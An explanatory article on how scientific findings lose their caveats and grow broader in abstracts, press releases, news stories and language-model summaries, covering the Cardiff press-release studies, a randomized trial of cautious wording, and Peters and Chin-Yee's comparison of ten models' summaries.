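# How scientific findings lose their caveats and grow broader when they are summarized

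## What a caveat does and how a summary loses it

Researchers test particular people, at particular doses, for a particular length of time, and they word their findings to reflect those limits. A caveat is a statement of what limits a finding, such as "this study cannot show cause". A hedge is wording that lowers the writer's commitment to a claim, such as "may", "suggests" or "possible". Qualifiers include caveats, hedges and any other wording that restricts a claim's scope, which is the people, conditions, doses, times or systems to which the writer applies it.

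Most people never read the papers. They read press releases, news stories and, increasingly, summaries from language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. All of these are shorter than the paper and often leave out its qualifiers. A summary can stay on topic and still make a claim that is broader in scope than the one in the source text. This is called an overgeneralization.

### A diabetes trial in one sentence

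A trial published in 2022 tested dulaglutide, a once-weekly injection for type 2 diabetes, in 154 patients aged 10 to 17. The investigators concluded that the drug, at either 0.75 mg or 1.5 mg, "was superior to placebo" at controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks, with or without metformin or basal insulin. The drug had no effect on body-mass index. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) gave the abstract to LLaMA 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta. The model produced the claim that dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in youths with type 2 diabetes.

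The age group survives. Not much else does.

The summary leaves out an important detail, the dose. Adults can take dulaglutide at up to 4.5 mg a week. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) extended the drug to patients aged 10 and over only at the two doses in the trial (Archdeacon, 2022, *CDTL Review and Division Summary Memo for Regulatory Action*). The agency still required the manufacturer to run a trial of the higher doses in children.

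The summary also omits the 26-week time frame, so its readers have no reason to suspect that blood sugar control tended to worsen afterwards. The 26 weeks were the blinded part of the trial, after which everyone received dulaglutide for another 26 weeks. Gujral and Rapaport (2022), in *Pediatric diabetes update*, noted that glycated haemoglobin, the trial's main measure of blood sugar control, tended to rise during that second period, perhaps because the underlying disease was progressing quickly.

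The summary leaves out the placebo, so readers can't tell what "effective" is being compared with. The trial did not compare dulaglutide with liraglutide or exenatide, two related drugs that regulators had already approved for young patients, but a doctor could easily read "effective treatment option" to mean that it works as well as they do. The summary also omits the BMI result, even though every participant was above the 85th percentile for BMI and the public knows this class of drugs largely for weight loss.

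The summary also changes "was" to "is", which turns a result in 154 patients into a general claim about the drug. It adds the word "safe", although the investigators' concluding sentence made no claim about safety. Elsewhere in the abstract, they reported a safety profile consistent with that in adults, along with more gastrointestinal side effects than on placebo. The summary reduces these findings to a single overall judgment.

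People can also drop caveats without a language model. HCPLive, a news site for clinicians, used both "effective" and "safe" in the title of its article on the trial, but wrote in the text that the results "suggest" that dulaglutide "could" help.

### Seven kinds of loss

Researchers count different kinds of changes, so it helps to name them. The hedge example below comes from *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), and the animal finding comes from Archdeacon's memo. The omitted limitation and the summary of the animal finding are invented for illustration. The other examples come from Peters and Chin-Yee.

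| Kind of loss | Source | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge removed | For fashion models, a strong social media presence "may be more important" than a top agency | It "can matter more" |
| Limitation omitted | Tea drinkers lived longer, but the study cannot show cause | Tea drinkers lived longer |
| Quantified claim made generic | Disinformation harmed "participants' climate change beliefs" | Disinformation "undermines individuals' beliefs in climate change" |
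| Past tense made present | Caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature heartbeats | It "does not significantly increase" them |
| Correlation made cause | Each healthy factor "was associated with an incrementally lower risk" of diabetes | Each healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk" |
| Animal result applied to people | Dulaglutide slightly sped up sexual maturation in female rats | Dulaglutide brings on early puberty |
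| Description made recommendation | Findings "have immediate implications for government communicators" | Communicators "should consider" more formal designs |

In a hospital, a change as small as "may be" to "can" could affect a patient's treatment. Belem and colleagues describe a radiology report that listed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) as one possible explanation for extra empty space behind a patient's breastbone. A small language model, Qwen3 8B, paraphrased the sentence and attributed the space to COPD without any hedge. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, give the example of "possible pneumonia" becoming "pneumonia". A clinician who reads "possible" may order more imaging, whereas a definite diagnosis may lead straight to treatment.

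Limitations often have their own section in a paper, so a writer can leave them out by not reading it. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) provides some evidence that the section matters. It applied trained classifiers to 1.1 million pairs of findings from papers and the news. Journalists tended to tone down findings from abstracts but overstate findings that the scientists had discussed under limitations.

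Several kinds of loss can occur in one sentence. The diabetes example changes from correlation to cause and from past to present, and Peters and Chin-Yee classify it as a change of tense. They counted generics, present-tense claims and recommendations, so a shift to causal language alone did not affect their totals. Some of their cases are less clear-cut. In one, researchers wrote that their results were "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet", which is already close to a recommendation, and the model wrote that the diet "should be considered".

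The rat finding shows why scope across species should have its own row. The acceleration was statistically significant under aggressive dosing. But after looking at the animal evidence for the whole class of drugs, the FDA's reviewers judged a biologically significant effect on puberty in children unlikely. Someone who dropped the word "rats" would pass on a real result but contradict the reviewers' conclusion.

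A generic is a present-tense claim about a whole category with no quantifier, such as "statins reduce heart attacks". The form is so ordinary that it is easy to miss. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) contrasts "people benefit from a Mediterranean diet", which is a generic, with "some people benefit from a Mediterranean diet", which is not. The generic doesn't specify whether the benefit applies to some people, many people or everyone. This makes it hard to refute, because a person who ate the diet and didn't benefit is not a counterexample. Readers often take generics to apply broadly, but scientists use them even for small, unrepresentative samples.

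The news release on Peters and Chin-Yee's own study leaves out a caveat. The release, which Scimex carries under the title *AI summaries of scientific research oversimplify findings*, opens with "AI chatbots overgeneralise", but only six of the ten models in the study differed significantly from the abstracts they summarized.

### Why qualifiers are easy to drop

The investigators' conclusion about dulaglutide still reads well if you remove the dose, the 26 weeks, the metformin and insulin, and the BMI. If you remove "dulaglutide" or "was superior", it is no longer a complete sentence. A sentence needs its subject and verb but can do without most of its qualifiers, so an editor short of space will find those easiest to cut. The shortened sentence is still about the right drug and the right disease, so it will pass a quick check for relevance.

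Lack of space cannot fully explain why summaries lose caveats, however. *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists for the Treatment of Type 2 Diabetes*, a review of this class of drugs in young people, sums up the trial's conclusion in nineteen words (counting "T2D" as one). It keeps both doses, the placebo and the past tense. LLaMA's sentence is eighteen words long, but it replaces such details with "effective and safe treatment option", which was not in the investigators' conclusion. Belem and colleagues, who had models paraphrase single sentences, likewise found that differences in length did not fully explain the rise in certainty.

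Where a caveat appears also matters. The American Diabetes Association's press release on the trial, *Data Shows Potential Breakthrough Treatment Option for Glucose Management in Adolescents*, includes the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks in its text but not in its headline.

### Fidelity and warrant

Some broader claims are justified. Researchers run a trial on 154 teenagers to learn how to treat others, which requires generalizing from the sample to people outside it. Peters and Chin-Yee call generalization an essential part of scientific knowledge where the evidence supports it, and they grant that the public wants to know what results mean for them now. Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, goes further, arguing that what counts as a mistake depends on what one thinks summaries are for.

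Fidelity is agreement between a summary and its source text, and warrant is the support that the underlying evidence gives a claim. A claim in a summary can have either one without the other.

LLaMA's sentence about dulaglutide was unfaithful to the abstract, but part of it was well supported. Archdeacon wrote that the trial had convincingly demonstrated efficacy at both doses, and the FDA's reviewers considered the safety profile in children comparable to that in adults. The FDA also generalized, from 154 patients who all had a high BMI to everyone aged 10 and over with type 2 diabetes. But it did so after separate reviews of the statistics, the pharmacology and the safety data, and it would not generalize to the higher doses. It was judging which limits the evidence allowed it to drop, which is different from leaving them all out because the sentence reads better.

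A summary can also be faithful to a paper that overstates its findings. Peters, Krauss and Braganza, in *Generalization bias in science*, argue that researchers often generalize automatically and unintentionally, and frequently go beyond their evidence. If they are right, a model that reproduced every abstract perfectly would still pass on many unwarranted claims.

Peters and Chin-Yee measured how faithful summaries were to the original papers and did not assess whether the papers' conclusions were justified. Their overgeneralization rates therefore show how often summaries went beyond the source, and some of those broader claims may still be true. Fidelity still seems the right test when someone asks only for a summary, because that reader wants to know what the researchers concluded and can't tell whether an inference came from them or from the summarizer. A reader who asks what a study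 means for patients is asking for an inference, and it should be labelled as one.

Losing a caveat also differs from inventing a fact, the better-known failing of language models. Peters and Chin-Yee describe overgeneralization as a subtle form of "hallucination", the usual term for such inventions, but the two call for different checks. A checker can catch an invented fact by looking for each of the summary's statements in the source. This works badly for lost caveats, because everything left in the summary may be traceable to the source. The checker has to start from the source and look for what is missing from the summary. Du and colleagues make a similar point about clinical text, where a model's output can be fluent and factually grounded but still distort the meaning by altering the uncertainty. They recommend evaluating uncertainty separately, and Belem and colleagues also treat expressed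 certainty as separate from factual truth.

### How to read an odds ratio

Many studies of lost caveats report their results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of an outcome are the number of cases with it divided by the number without it. An odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another, so a ratio of 1 means the odds are the same in both groups.

Peters and Chin-Yee classed a conclusion as "generalized" if it contained a generic, a present-tense claim or a recommendation. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalized conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's 100 summaries of those abstracts. The percentage was 3.25 times as high in the summaries, but the odds ratio was 7.4, because the odds rose from 0.25 (20/80) to 1.86 (65/35).

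| Text | Generalized | Not generalized | Odds | Odds ratio | Ratio of percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical abstracts | 20 | 80 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-4o summaries | 65 | 35 | 1.86 | 7.4 | 3.25 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B summaries | 89 | 11 | 8.09 | 32 | 4.45 |

The gap between the odds ratio and the ratio of percentages widens as the outcome becomes more common. Even if all 100 summaries had generalized conclusions, their percentage would be only five times that of the abstracts. The odds have no upper limit, because they are the number of summaries with generalized conclusions divided by the number without, which shrinks towards zero. For rare outcomes the two ratios nearly agree. An increase from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100 doubles the percentage and gives an odds ratio of 2.02.

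Peters and Chin-Yee themselves describe odds ratios as "times more likely". In their statistical model, which adjusts for prompts and settings, the figure for LLaMA 3.3 is 39 times, which makes sense only for odds. The most widely repeated number was 4.85, the odds ratio between AI summaries and expert-written ones. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported this as "five times more likely" and applied it to Llama and to all 4,900 summaries in the study. But the comparison with experts included no Llama model and used only the 600 summaries of full-length articles.

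Converting an odds ratio into a ratio of percentages requires knowing one of the percentages. If, for illustration, 40% of expert summaries contained generalized conclusions, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 76% of AI summaries did, which is 1.9 times the expert percentage.

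## Comparisons and trials of press releases and health news

A caveat can disappear in a paper's abstract, in the press release or in the news story, though people tend to blame the journalist when health news overstates a study. Journalists often work from a press release, a short announcement that a university, journal or research funder writes for the media. Universities rarely send one out until the scientists have approved it. Researchers at Cardiff University, among others, have compared papers, releases and news stories to find out where caveats disappear.

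### The Cardiff method

For *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) matched the 462 health-related press releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011 with the papers behind them and with 668 news stories. Coding one paper, its release and its news took three to four hours. A second coder repeated about a quarter of the work and agreed with the first 91% of the time.

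The coders recorded an exaggeration whenever a release or news story made a stronger claim than the paper did. Sumner and colleagues did not try to judge whether the paper itself was right, since they were not experts in every field and experts often disagree.

Sumner and colleagues looked for exaggeration in advice, in causal claims and in claims about relevance to humans. The causal claims were all based on correlational studies, in which researchers observe people without intervening. If such a study finds more cancer among people who drink more wine, wine might cause the cancer, illness might lead people to drink, or wine drinkers might share another habit that raises their risk. The coders placed each text's main claim on a seven-step scale. In the table, the examples for steps 3 to 7 come from Sumner and colleagues, and the other two are illustrations.

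| Step | Kind of statement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Nothing about wine and cancer |
| 2 | No relation | Drinking wine does not raise cancer risk |
| 3 | Correlational | Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates |
| 4 | Ambiguous | Drinking wine linked to cancer risk |
| 5 | Conditionally causal | Drinking wine might increase cancer risk |
| 6 | Can cause | Drinking wine can increase cancer risk |
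| 7 | Causal | Drinking wine increases cancer risk |

The coders compared the strongest claim in the paper's abstract or discussion with the title and first two sentences of the press release or news story, where writers usually put the main point. A headline with "increases" counts as an exaggeration if the paper has "associated with", even if the journalist explains the study's limits further down. The coders searched the whole text separately for caveats.

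The advice scale has four levels: no advice, implicit advice ("cutting down on wine may be the best way to prevent cancer"), explicit advice to someone other than the public ("doctors should ask patients about wine") and explicit advice to the reader ("drink less wine"). For research on animals, cells or computer simulations, the coders noted whether the writer presented the result as non-human, implicitly human or explicitly human. In a report on a rat study, for example, a sentence about "a pregnant mother's stress level" counts as implicitly human.

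### Where the exaggeration starts

Of the releases that Sumner and colleagues could compare on each point, 40% gave stronger advice than the paper, 33% made a stronger causal claim and 36% claimed greater relevance to humans.

News stories mostly followed the release. When the release exaggerated a causal claim, 81% of the resulting stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not (odds ratio 20). The figures were 58% and 17% for advice (odds ratio 6.5), and 86% and 10% for human relevance (odds ratio 56). The last odds ratio is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 15 to 211) because only 48 releases on non-human research had any news coverage.

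Journalists also added some exaggeration themselves. Multiplying the causal percentages by the number of stories in each group suggests that about 70% of the exaggerated stories followed an exaggerated release, while about 30% followed a release that matched the paper.

The measured rate of exaggeration depends on the scale used to grade causal claims. On the Cardiff group's original scale, a release that turned "associated with" into "might increase" counted as exaggerated, although many readers would not notice a difference. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Correlation-to-Causation Exaggeration in Press Releases*, report that the group later merged steps 3 to 5 of the scale, which lowered the share of releases with exaggerated causal claims from 33% to 19%. The link between exaggeration in releases and exaggeration in news remained after the change.

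One reason for that link may be that few journalists seek comment from outside experts. *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news* (Bossema, Burger and colleagues, 2019) examined the same UK stories and 185 Dutch ones. In both countries, only about 7% of stories quoted an outside expert who was not quoted in the press release. The odds of causal exaggeration were 2.6 times as high in stories without such a quote. This doesn't show that quoting an expert prevents exaggeration, because a journalist with time to phone an expert also has time to read the paper.

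Phoning the original researchers can help reporters catch errors. In one of the Dutch cases, the press release and the news stories claimed that creative jobs protect against Parkinson's disease. When a reporter from the newspaper *De Volkskrant* asked one of the researchers about this, the researcher said the coverage did not represent the paper quite correctly.

The link also does not prove that exaggerated releases cause exaggerated news. Matt Shipman, a press officer at North Carolina State University, told National Geographic that a researcher prone to exaggeration could be the source of the hype. That researcher might exaggerate to both the press office and reporters. Some findings may also lead anyone who writes about them to infer causation. Still, journalists rely heavily on releases and take many of their quotes straight from them.

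Sumner and colleagues avoided shifting the blame from journalists to press officers, because scientists help draft and approve most university releases. In a preliminary survey, a surprising number of scientists said their own releases were exaggerated.

### Spin in the abstract

When a study uses the paper as the baseline, a press release that repeats an overstated result from the abstract word for word counts as accurate.

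In *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues (2012) checked each press release and news story against the trial's results for spin, meaning reporting that makes a treatment look better than the results justify, whether or not on purpose. A common form was to ignore that the primary outcome, the main measure of whether the treatment worked, had shown no statistically significant effect. Another was to report that patients improved during treatment, when the question was whether they improved more than the control group.

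In a sample of 70 press releases about randomized trials, spin appeared in 47% of the releases and in the conclusions of 40% of the abstracts. When the abstract had spin, 93% of the releases did too, compared with 17% when it did not. After adjustment for other factors, a release was 5.6 times as likely to contain spin if the abstract did (a ratio of percentages, not an odds ratio). Whether a press officer had written the release or industry had paid for the trial made no difference.

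Yavchitz and colleagues found news coverage for 41 of the trials, so they could compare the abstract, press release and news for each. The same spin appeared in the release and the news for 16 of the 17 trials whose abstracts had spin. Of the 24 trials whose abstracts had none, only three had spin in the release, and in all three it also appeared in the news.

They also had pairs of assessors read either the full paper or the release and decide whether patients should get the treatment. The assessors judged 54% of the treatments beneficial and 26% neutral when they read the papers, compared with 79% beneficial and 3% neutral when they read the releases. Other researchers have run experiments to test whether spin has this effect on ordinary readers and clinicians.

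The study was small, and its two reviewers agreed only moderately when judging what counted as spin. They looked for spin in the abstract's conclusions but not in the rest of the paper, so some spin that seemed to start in the press release may have come from the paper.

The Cardiff coders counted only what the release added to the paper, whereas Yavchitz and colleagues counted all the spin in the release, including what it had inherited. The two groups can therefore both be right, even though Yavchitz and colleagues seem to point to the abstract as the source of the problem and the Cardiff group to the release. The Cardiff percentages are best read as what the release added to any overstatement already in the paper.

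Papers can overstate their evidence before the media report on them. Bossema and colleagues cite a review of the 50 health papers shared most online and the media articles about them. The reviewers judged that 34% of the papers and 48% of the media articles overstated the evidence for a causal effect.

### Replications and larger samples

The finding for causal claims has held up well. The finding for advice has not.

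Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, applied the same coding to 534 releases from eight journals, including the *Lancet*, the *BMJ*, *Science* and *Nature*. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, studied 348 releases from the original 20 universities, dating from the first halves of 2014 and 2015. This time two people coded everything.

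| Source of releases | Claim | Releases exaggerated | News exaggerated when the release was | News exaggerated when the release was not | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities, 2011 | Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 |
| Universities, 2011 | Causal | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 |
| Universities, 2011 | Human relevance | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 |
| Journals, 2011 | Advice | 23% | 46% | 25% | 2.4 |
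| Journals, 2011 | Causal | 21% | 80% | 26% | 11 |
| Universities, 2014–15 | Advice | 51% | 49% | 60% | 0.7 |
| Universities, 2014–15 | Causal | 27% | 82% | 16% | 24 |
| Universities, 2014–15 | Human relevance | 21% | 72% | 9% | 26.5 |

In all three samples, about 80% of news stories exaggerated causal claims when the press release had done so. For advice, the link between exaggeration in releases and in news was weaker in the journal sample and not statistically significant in the replication (odds ratio 0.7).

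Bratton and colleagues think the problem is the definition of exaggerated advice. If researchers find that people who eat chocolate have less of some disease, a responsible press officer might add a warning not to eat too much of it. If the paper contains no advice, the coders have to record that warning as an exaggeration, even though they were looking for advice to eat more chocolate. Advice also has to change with its audience, because a recommendation to doctors is of little use to a newspaper reader. The replication had no step for implicit advice, which may have contributed to the different result. Either way, the 40% figure for advice deserves much less weight than the figure for causal claims.

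The Concordat on Openness on Animal Research may explain why exaggerated human relevance fell from 36% to 21%. Most of these universities began signing it in 2014, and it commits them to mentioning animal research in their press releases. Press officers and researchers told the Cardiff group that they sometimes did not mention that a study used animals, to avoid drawing attention to animal research facilities. If the concordat explains the fall, at least some of these caveats were left out because institutions preferred not to mention the animals.

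Journals' press releases exaggerated less than universities' did, even though authors tend to have less say over journal releases. This casts some doubt on some scientists' belief that they restrain their press officers. Sumner and colleagues suggest the reason may be that journals feel less competition for attention.

Schat, Bossema and colleagues (2018) found an even tighter link in *Overdreven gezondheidsnieuws* ("Exaggerated health news"), a study of 129 press releases from Dutch universities and medical centres. When a release exaggerated its conclusion or causal claim, 92% of the news stories did too, compared with 6% when it did not.

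All these samples are small enough for people to read, but Yu and colleagues trained language classifiers to compare far more releases with the conclusions of the papers' abstracts. Of the 6,244 releases for papers whose conclusions made only correlational claims, 22% turned these into direct causal claims. University releases again did this more often (25%) than journal releases (17%).

### Evidence that news is more cautious

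One large study seems to point the other way. Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, had people rate scientific findings by how certain they sounded and trained a model to predict the ratings. They then applied the model to 6,586 findings that appeared both in an abstract and in a US news story. The news versions sounded less certain than the abstracts.

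The disagreement is partly about what counts as caution. A journalist who replaces an exact number with "roughly 40%" makes the sentence less certain, but the claim still applies to as many people and can be just as causal. Pei and Jurgens found that journalists were especially likely to be vague about numbers.

The two groups also read different parts of the story. The Cardiff coders used the headline and opening, while Pei and Jurgens picked out sentences with words such as "find" or "conclude", wherever they appeared. A story can open with a bold causal claim and become more careful later, so both measurements could be correct. The findings conflict if either is used to claim that journalists always make science sound more certain, which is false.

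Pei and Jurgens also showed why counting hedges is a poor way to measure caution. The number of hedges in a finding correlated only moderately (0.55) with how certain people thought it sounded. One of their examples, "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship", is plainly a caveat but contains none of the hedge words on their list.

### Does caution cost coverage?

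The Cardiff group found little evidence that exaggeration helps a press release get news coverage, although scientists and press officers may tolerate some exaggeration because they assume that a cautious release will get no coverage. In the 2011 university sample, 57% of releases with exaggerated causal claims led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others. Sumner and colleagues found similar seven-point gaps for exaggerated advice and exaggerated claims of human relevance, and none of the three gaps was statistically significant.

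However, the lack of a significant difference does not show that there is no difference. In seven of the eight comparisons from the three UK samples, exaggerated releases got news coverage more often, by between 1 and 17 percentage points. None of these seven differences was significant, and the comparisons are not fully independent because the same release can appear in more than one. In the eighth, journal releases with exaggerated advice got coverage clearly less often (34% against 53%). Schat and colleagues found that exaggerated Dutch releases were 1.45 times as likely to get coverage, with a confidence interval from 1.02 to 2.04.

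Exaggeration might slightly improve a press release's chance of news coverage, but it isn't necessary, because in most of the UK comparisons around half of the releases without it got coverage.

The case that caveats do no harm is somewhat stronger. Because caveats are rare, Sumner and colleagues pooled the university and journal samples from 2011, for a total of 996 releases and 1,250 news stories. Only 15% of releases with explicit advice included a caveat about that advice, and 14% of releases on correlational research included one about the main claim. A typical caveat was that researchers still need to find out whether vitamin D prevents bowel cancer or whether people with more vitamin D are healthier in general.

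Among press releases on correlational research, 63% of those with a caveat got news coverage, compared with 47% of those without. Among releases that gave advice, 48% of those with a caveat about the advice got coverage, compared with 56% of those without, but only 29 releases had such a caveat and the difference could easily be due to chance.

Journalists didn't always cut the caveats, either. When the release had a caveat about a causal claim, so did 46% of the news stories, compared with 10% when it had none. For advice it was 47% and 8.5%. These percentages correspond to odds ratios of 7.6 and 9.5. (The paper's abstract gives 9.5 for causal claims as well, which doesn't match the percentages.)

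Sumner and colleagues found no association between caveats and exaggeration, so a press release could have an inflated headline and still include a caveat. Samuel, Williams and Gardner (2015), in *UK science press officers, professional vision and the generation of expectations*, interviewed press officers who cared that a caveat was present but not necessarily about where it was. Journalists have often pointed out that people are unlikely to read a whole article, so readers may miss a caveat in the last paragraph.

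All of this evidence is observational, and press officers may have felt free to include caveats only when they already expected a story to do well. An experiment can isolate the caveat's effect by using releases that are otherwise identical. Bratton and colleagues describe one in which trainee journalists judged the newsworthiness of such releases. Neither the caveat nor the strength of the causal claim appeared to affect their choices, which they mostly explained by the appeal of the topic and the size of the audience. Working journalists might choose differently, though, because they have editors and deadlines.

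### A randomized trial

Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tested cautious wording in real press releases. Nine UK press offices at universities, journals and funders sent the researchers their health releases just before publication. The researchers randomly assigned each release to receive one of two changes, both or neither.

One suggested change was to match the headline and main claim to the evidence. For an observational study, the researchers suggested "may increase" or "is associated with" in place of "increases". For an experiment, a direct causal claim could stay. The other change was to add a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect, which for observational research meant an explicit caveat. Releases in the control group got a harmless wording change, such as "drink" for "beverage". The press office could accept, edit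 or reject any suggestion.

The trial included 312 releases, which led to 2,257 news items. The people who coded the news did not know which group a release belonged to or what its final version contained.

Adams and colleagues analysed the results in two ways. The intention-to-treat analysis compared releases by the group they were randomly assigned to, even if the press office rejected the suggestion. The as-treated analysis compared releases by what they contained when they were issued, regardless of group.

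| Outcome | Intention-to-treat: change suggested v not | As-treated: present in final release v not |
|---|---|---|
| News headline matched the evidence | 56% v 52% | 60% v 32% |
| Main claim in news matched the evidence | 62% v 60% | 67% v 39% |
| News had a causality statement or caveat | 15% v 10% | 20% v under 1% |
| Release with matched claims got coverage | 55% v 55% | 58–60% in both |
| Release with a statement or caveat got coverage | 53% v 56% | 66% v 52% |

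In the intention-to-treat analysis, only the headline result was statistically significant. It came mainly from releases assigned to both changes, where 62% of headlines matched the evidence, compared with 49% to 52% in the other groups. The as-treated differences are much larger, but quoting only those would leave out the weaker intention-to-treat results.

The as-treated analysis has the same weakness as the earlier observational studies, even though its data come from a randomized trial, because the final wording was not assigned at random. Press offices accepted 59% of the caveats that the researchers suggested for press releases about observational studies. The offices and scientists who accepted them may have been more careful in general, or may have been announcing different sorts of research from those who refused. They might have got more careful coverage without the caveat.

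The intention-to-treat analysis avoids this problem, but many releases in its comparison groups were already cautious. Among releases for observational studies, the share whose draft included a caveat about causality had risen from under 10% in 2014–15 to over 30% before the researchers suggested anything. In the final versions, 40% of releases in the groups with suggested statements included this caveat, but so did 17% of the rest. The groups barely differed on main claims, which were suitably cautious in 91% of observational releases in one group and 82% in the other.

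Suppose that a caveat in a press release puts one into 20% of the resulting stories, and that almost no stories have one otherwise. The suggestions raised the share of releases with a caveat by 23 percentage points, so they should have raised the share of stories with one by only about 5 points, which is the difference Adams and colleagues found. This calculation is rough, since it predicts lower percentages in both groups than the 15% and 10% they observed, but it shows that the small randomized result is compatible with the large as-treated one. The randomized result is also compatible with no effect at all, so it doesn't confirm the as-treated result.

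The same dilution weakens the randomized evidence on coverage. Releases with a suggested statement got coverage slightly less often, 53% against 56%, and chance could explain the gap. But most of the suggestions changed nothing, because the caveat was already there or the press office refused it, so the comparison could miss a real drop in coverage caused by caveats. In the as-treated analysis, releases with a caveat got coverage more often, which is somewhat reassuring, although these releases may have been more interesting to begin with. Together with the earlier samples and the trainee experiment, these results provide no good evidence that caveats put journalists off, and the fear that they do seems to rest mostly on assumption.

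Two of the as-treated results are informative even without randomization. Fewer than 1% of news stories included a causality caveat when the press release had none, and 80% left it out when the release had one. A caveat in the release therefore seems nearly necessary for one to appear in the news, but far from sufficient.

### Did press offices change?

The rise in caution before the trial suggests that press offices can change without anyone editing their releases. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, examined whether the Cardiff findings had changed press releases. The *BMJ* had published those findings in December 2014, and they attracted a lot of attention among press officers. Bratton and colleagues compared releases from the first six months of 2014 with releases from the same months of 2015,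 using the same 20 universities and the *BMJ*. Software removed mentions of the year so that the coders would not know which period they were reading.

The share of releases that overstated correlational findings fell from 28% to 13% under the stricter definition of overstatement, which counts only "can cause" and direct causal claims. The odds ratio was 2.7, with a confidence interval from 1.03 to 6.97, so the result only just reached significance.

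Bratton and colleagues list most of the other possible explanations for the drop. Press offices may have hired new staff, and other groups were also criticizing health news at the time. Or 2014 may just have been a bad year. Under a similar definition the rate in 2011 was 19%, so 28% looks unusually high and the later 13% looks partly like a return to normal. In a much larger international sample, Yu and colleagues found that exaggeration declined slowly from 2010 onwards, with no sharp drop in 2014 or 2015. That doesn't rule out an effect on the UK offices that had heard most about the research, but it doesn't support a wider one.

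News stories changed less. The share with overstated causal claims fell from 30% to 20%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Bratton and colleagues point out that a drop of about this size is to be expected. If roughly 70% of stories overstate when the release does, and 15% overstate when it doesn't, then cutting overstated releases from 28% to 13% should cut overstated stories from about 30% to 22%. Better releases can only partly improve the news, because journalists also overstate findings from some careful releases.

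Bratton and colleagues could use only 98 of the 168 releases on correlational research in the comparison, because the papers behind the others already made causal claims. They estimate that about 40% of the papers made such claims, even after peer review. Repeating one of those claims in a release would not have counted as an overstatement in either year.

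## Comparisons of AI summaries with the papers they summarize

Language models now do some of the work of press officers and journalists, and researchers can check their summaries in much the same way, by comparing each one with its paper. Peters and Chin-Yee did this for 4,900 summaries from ten models. Most of the headlines about chatbots exaggerating science are based on their study.

### Ten models and three prompts

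Peters and Chin-Yee collected the 25 most recent abstracts, as of December 2023, from each of eight journals. Four are medical journals (the *Lancet*, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*), *JAMA* and the *BMJ*), and the other four, including *Nature* and *Science*, publish across disciplines. The models produced 4,300 summaries of these 200 abstracts. The other 600 summaries were of 100 full-length articles about clinical studies from the same four medical journals. Experts had also summarized each article for clinicians in *NEJM Journal Watch*.

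Peters and Chin-Yee began the study in January 2024 with four models that were already in wide use: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2 and Claude 2. In March 2025 they added six newer ones: ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 3.3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek. They ran some models through a programming interface, which let them control the settings, and others through public chat websites.

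The researchers tried three prompts. In the simple one, they asked for a summary of the main findings. In the systematic one, they added "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", a phrase that had improved accuracy on other tasks in earlier research. In the accuracy prompt, they told the model to "stay faithful to the source material" and not to introduce inaccuracies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI research summaries 'exaggerate findings', study warns* (2025).

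Two coders then classified the conclusion of every abstract, article and summary as "generalized" (containing a generic, a present-tense claim or a recommendation) or "restricted". A third coder, who did not know where the texts came from, checked 100 of them. Agreement was high, with a kappa between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

Peters and Chin-Yee counted overgeneralizations in two ways. First, they subtracted the number of source texts with generalized conclusions from the number of summaries with them. Second, they matched each summary to its source and counted the cases where only the summary generalized. The second count is higher because models sometimes narrowed a claim. Under the simple prompt, LLaMA 3.3 broadened the conclusions of 71 medical abstracts and narrowed those of two, so the first count is 69 and the second is 71.

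### Results by model

The table shows how many of each model's 100 summaries of medical abstracts had generalized conclusions. Twenty of the abstracts themselves had generalized conclusions. A dash means Peters and Chin-Yee report no count for that prompt.

| Model | Simple prompt | Systematic prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
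| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – | – |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |

Only 80 of the abstracts had a restricted conclusion that a model could broaden, and LLaMA 3.3, which did worst, broadened 71 of them. Its adjusted odds ratio of 39 compares the odds of a generalized summary, not the number of generalized summaries. Thirty-nine times as many would be 780 out of 100, which is impossible.

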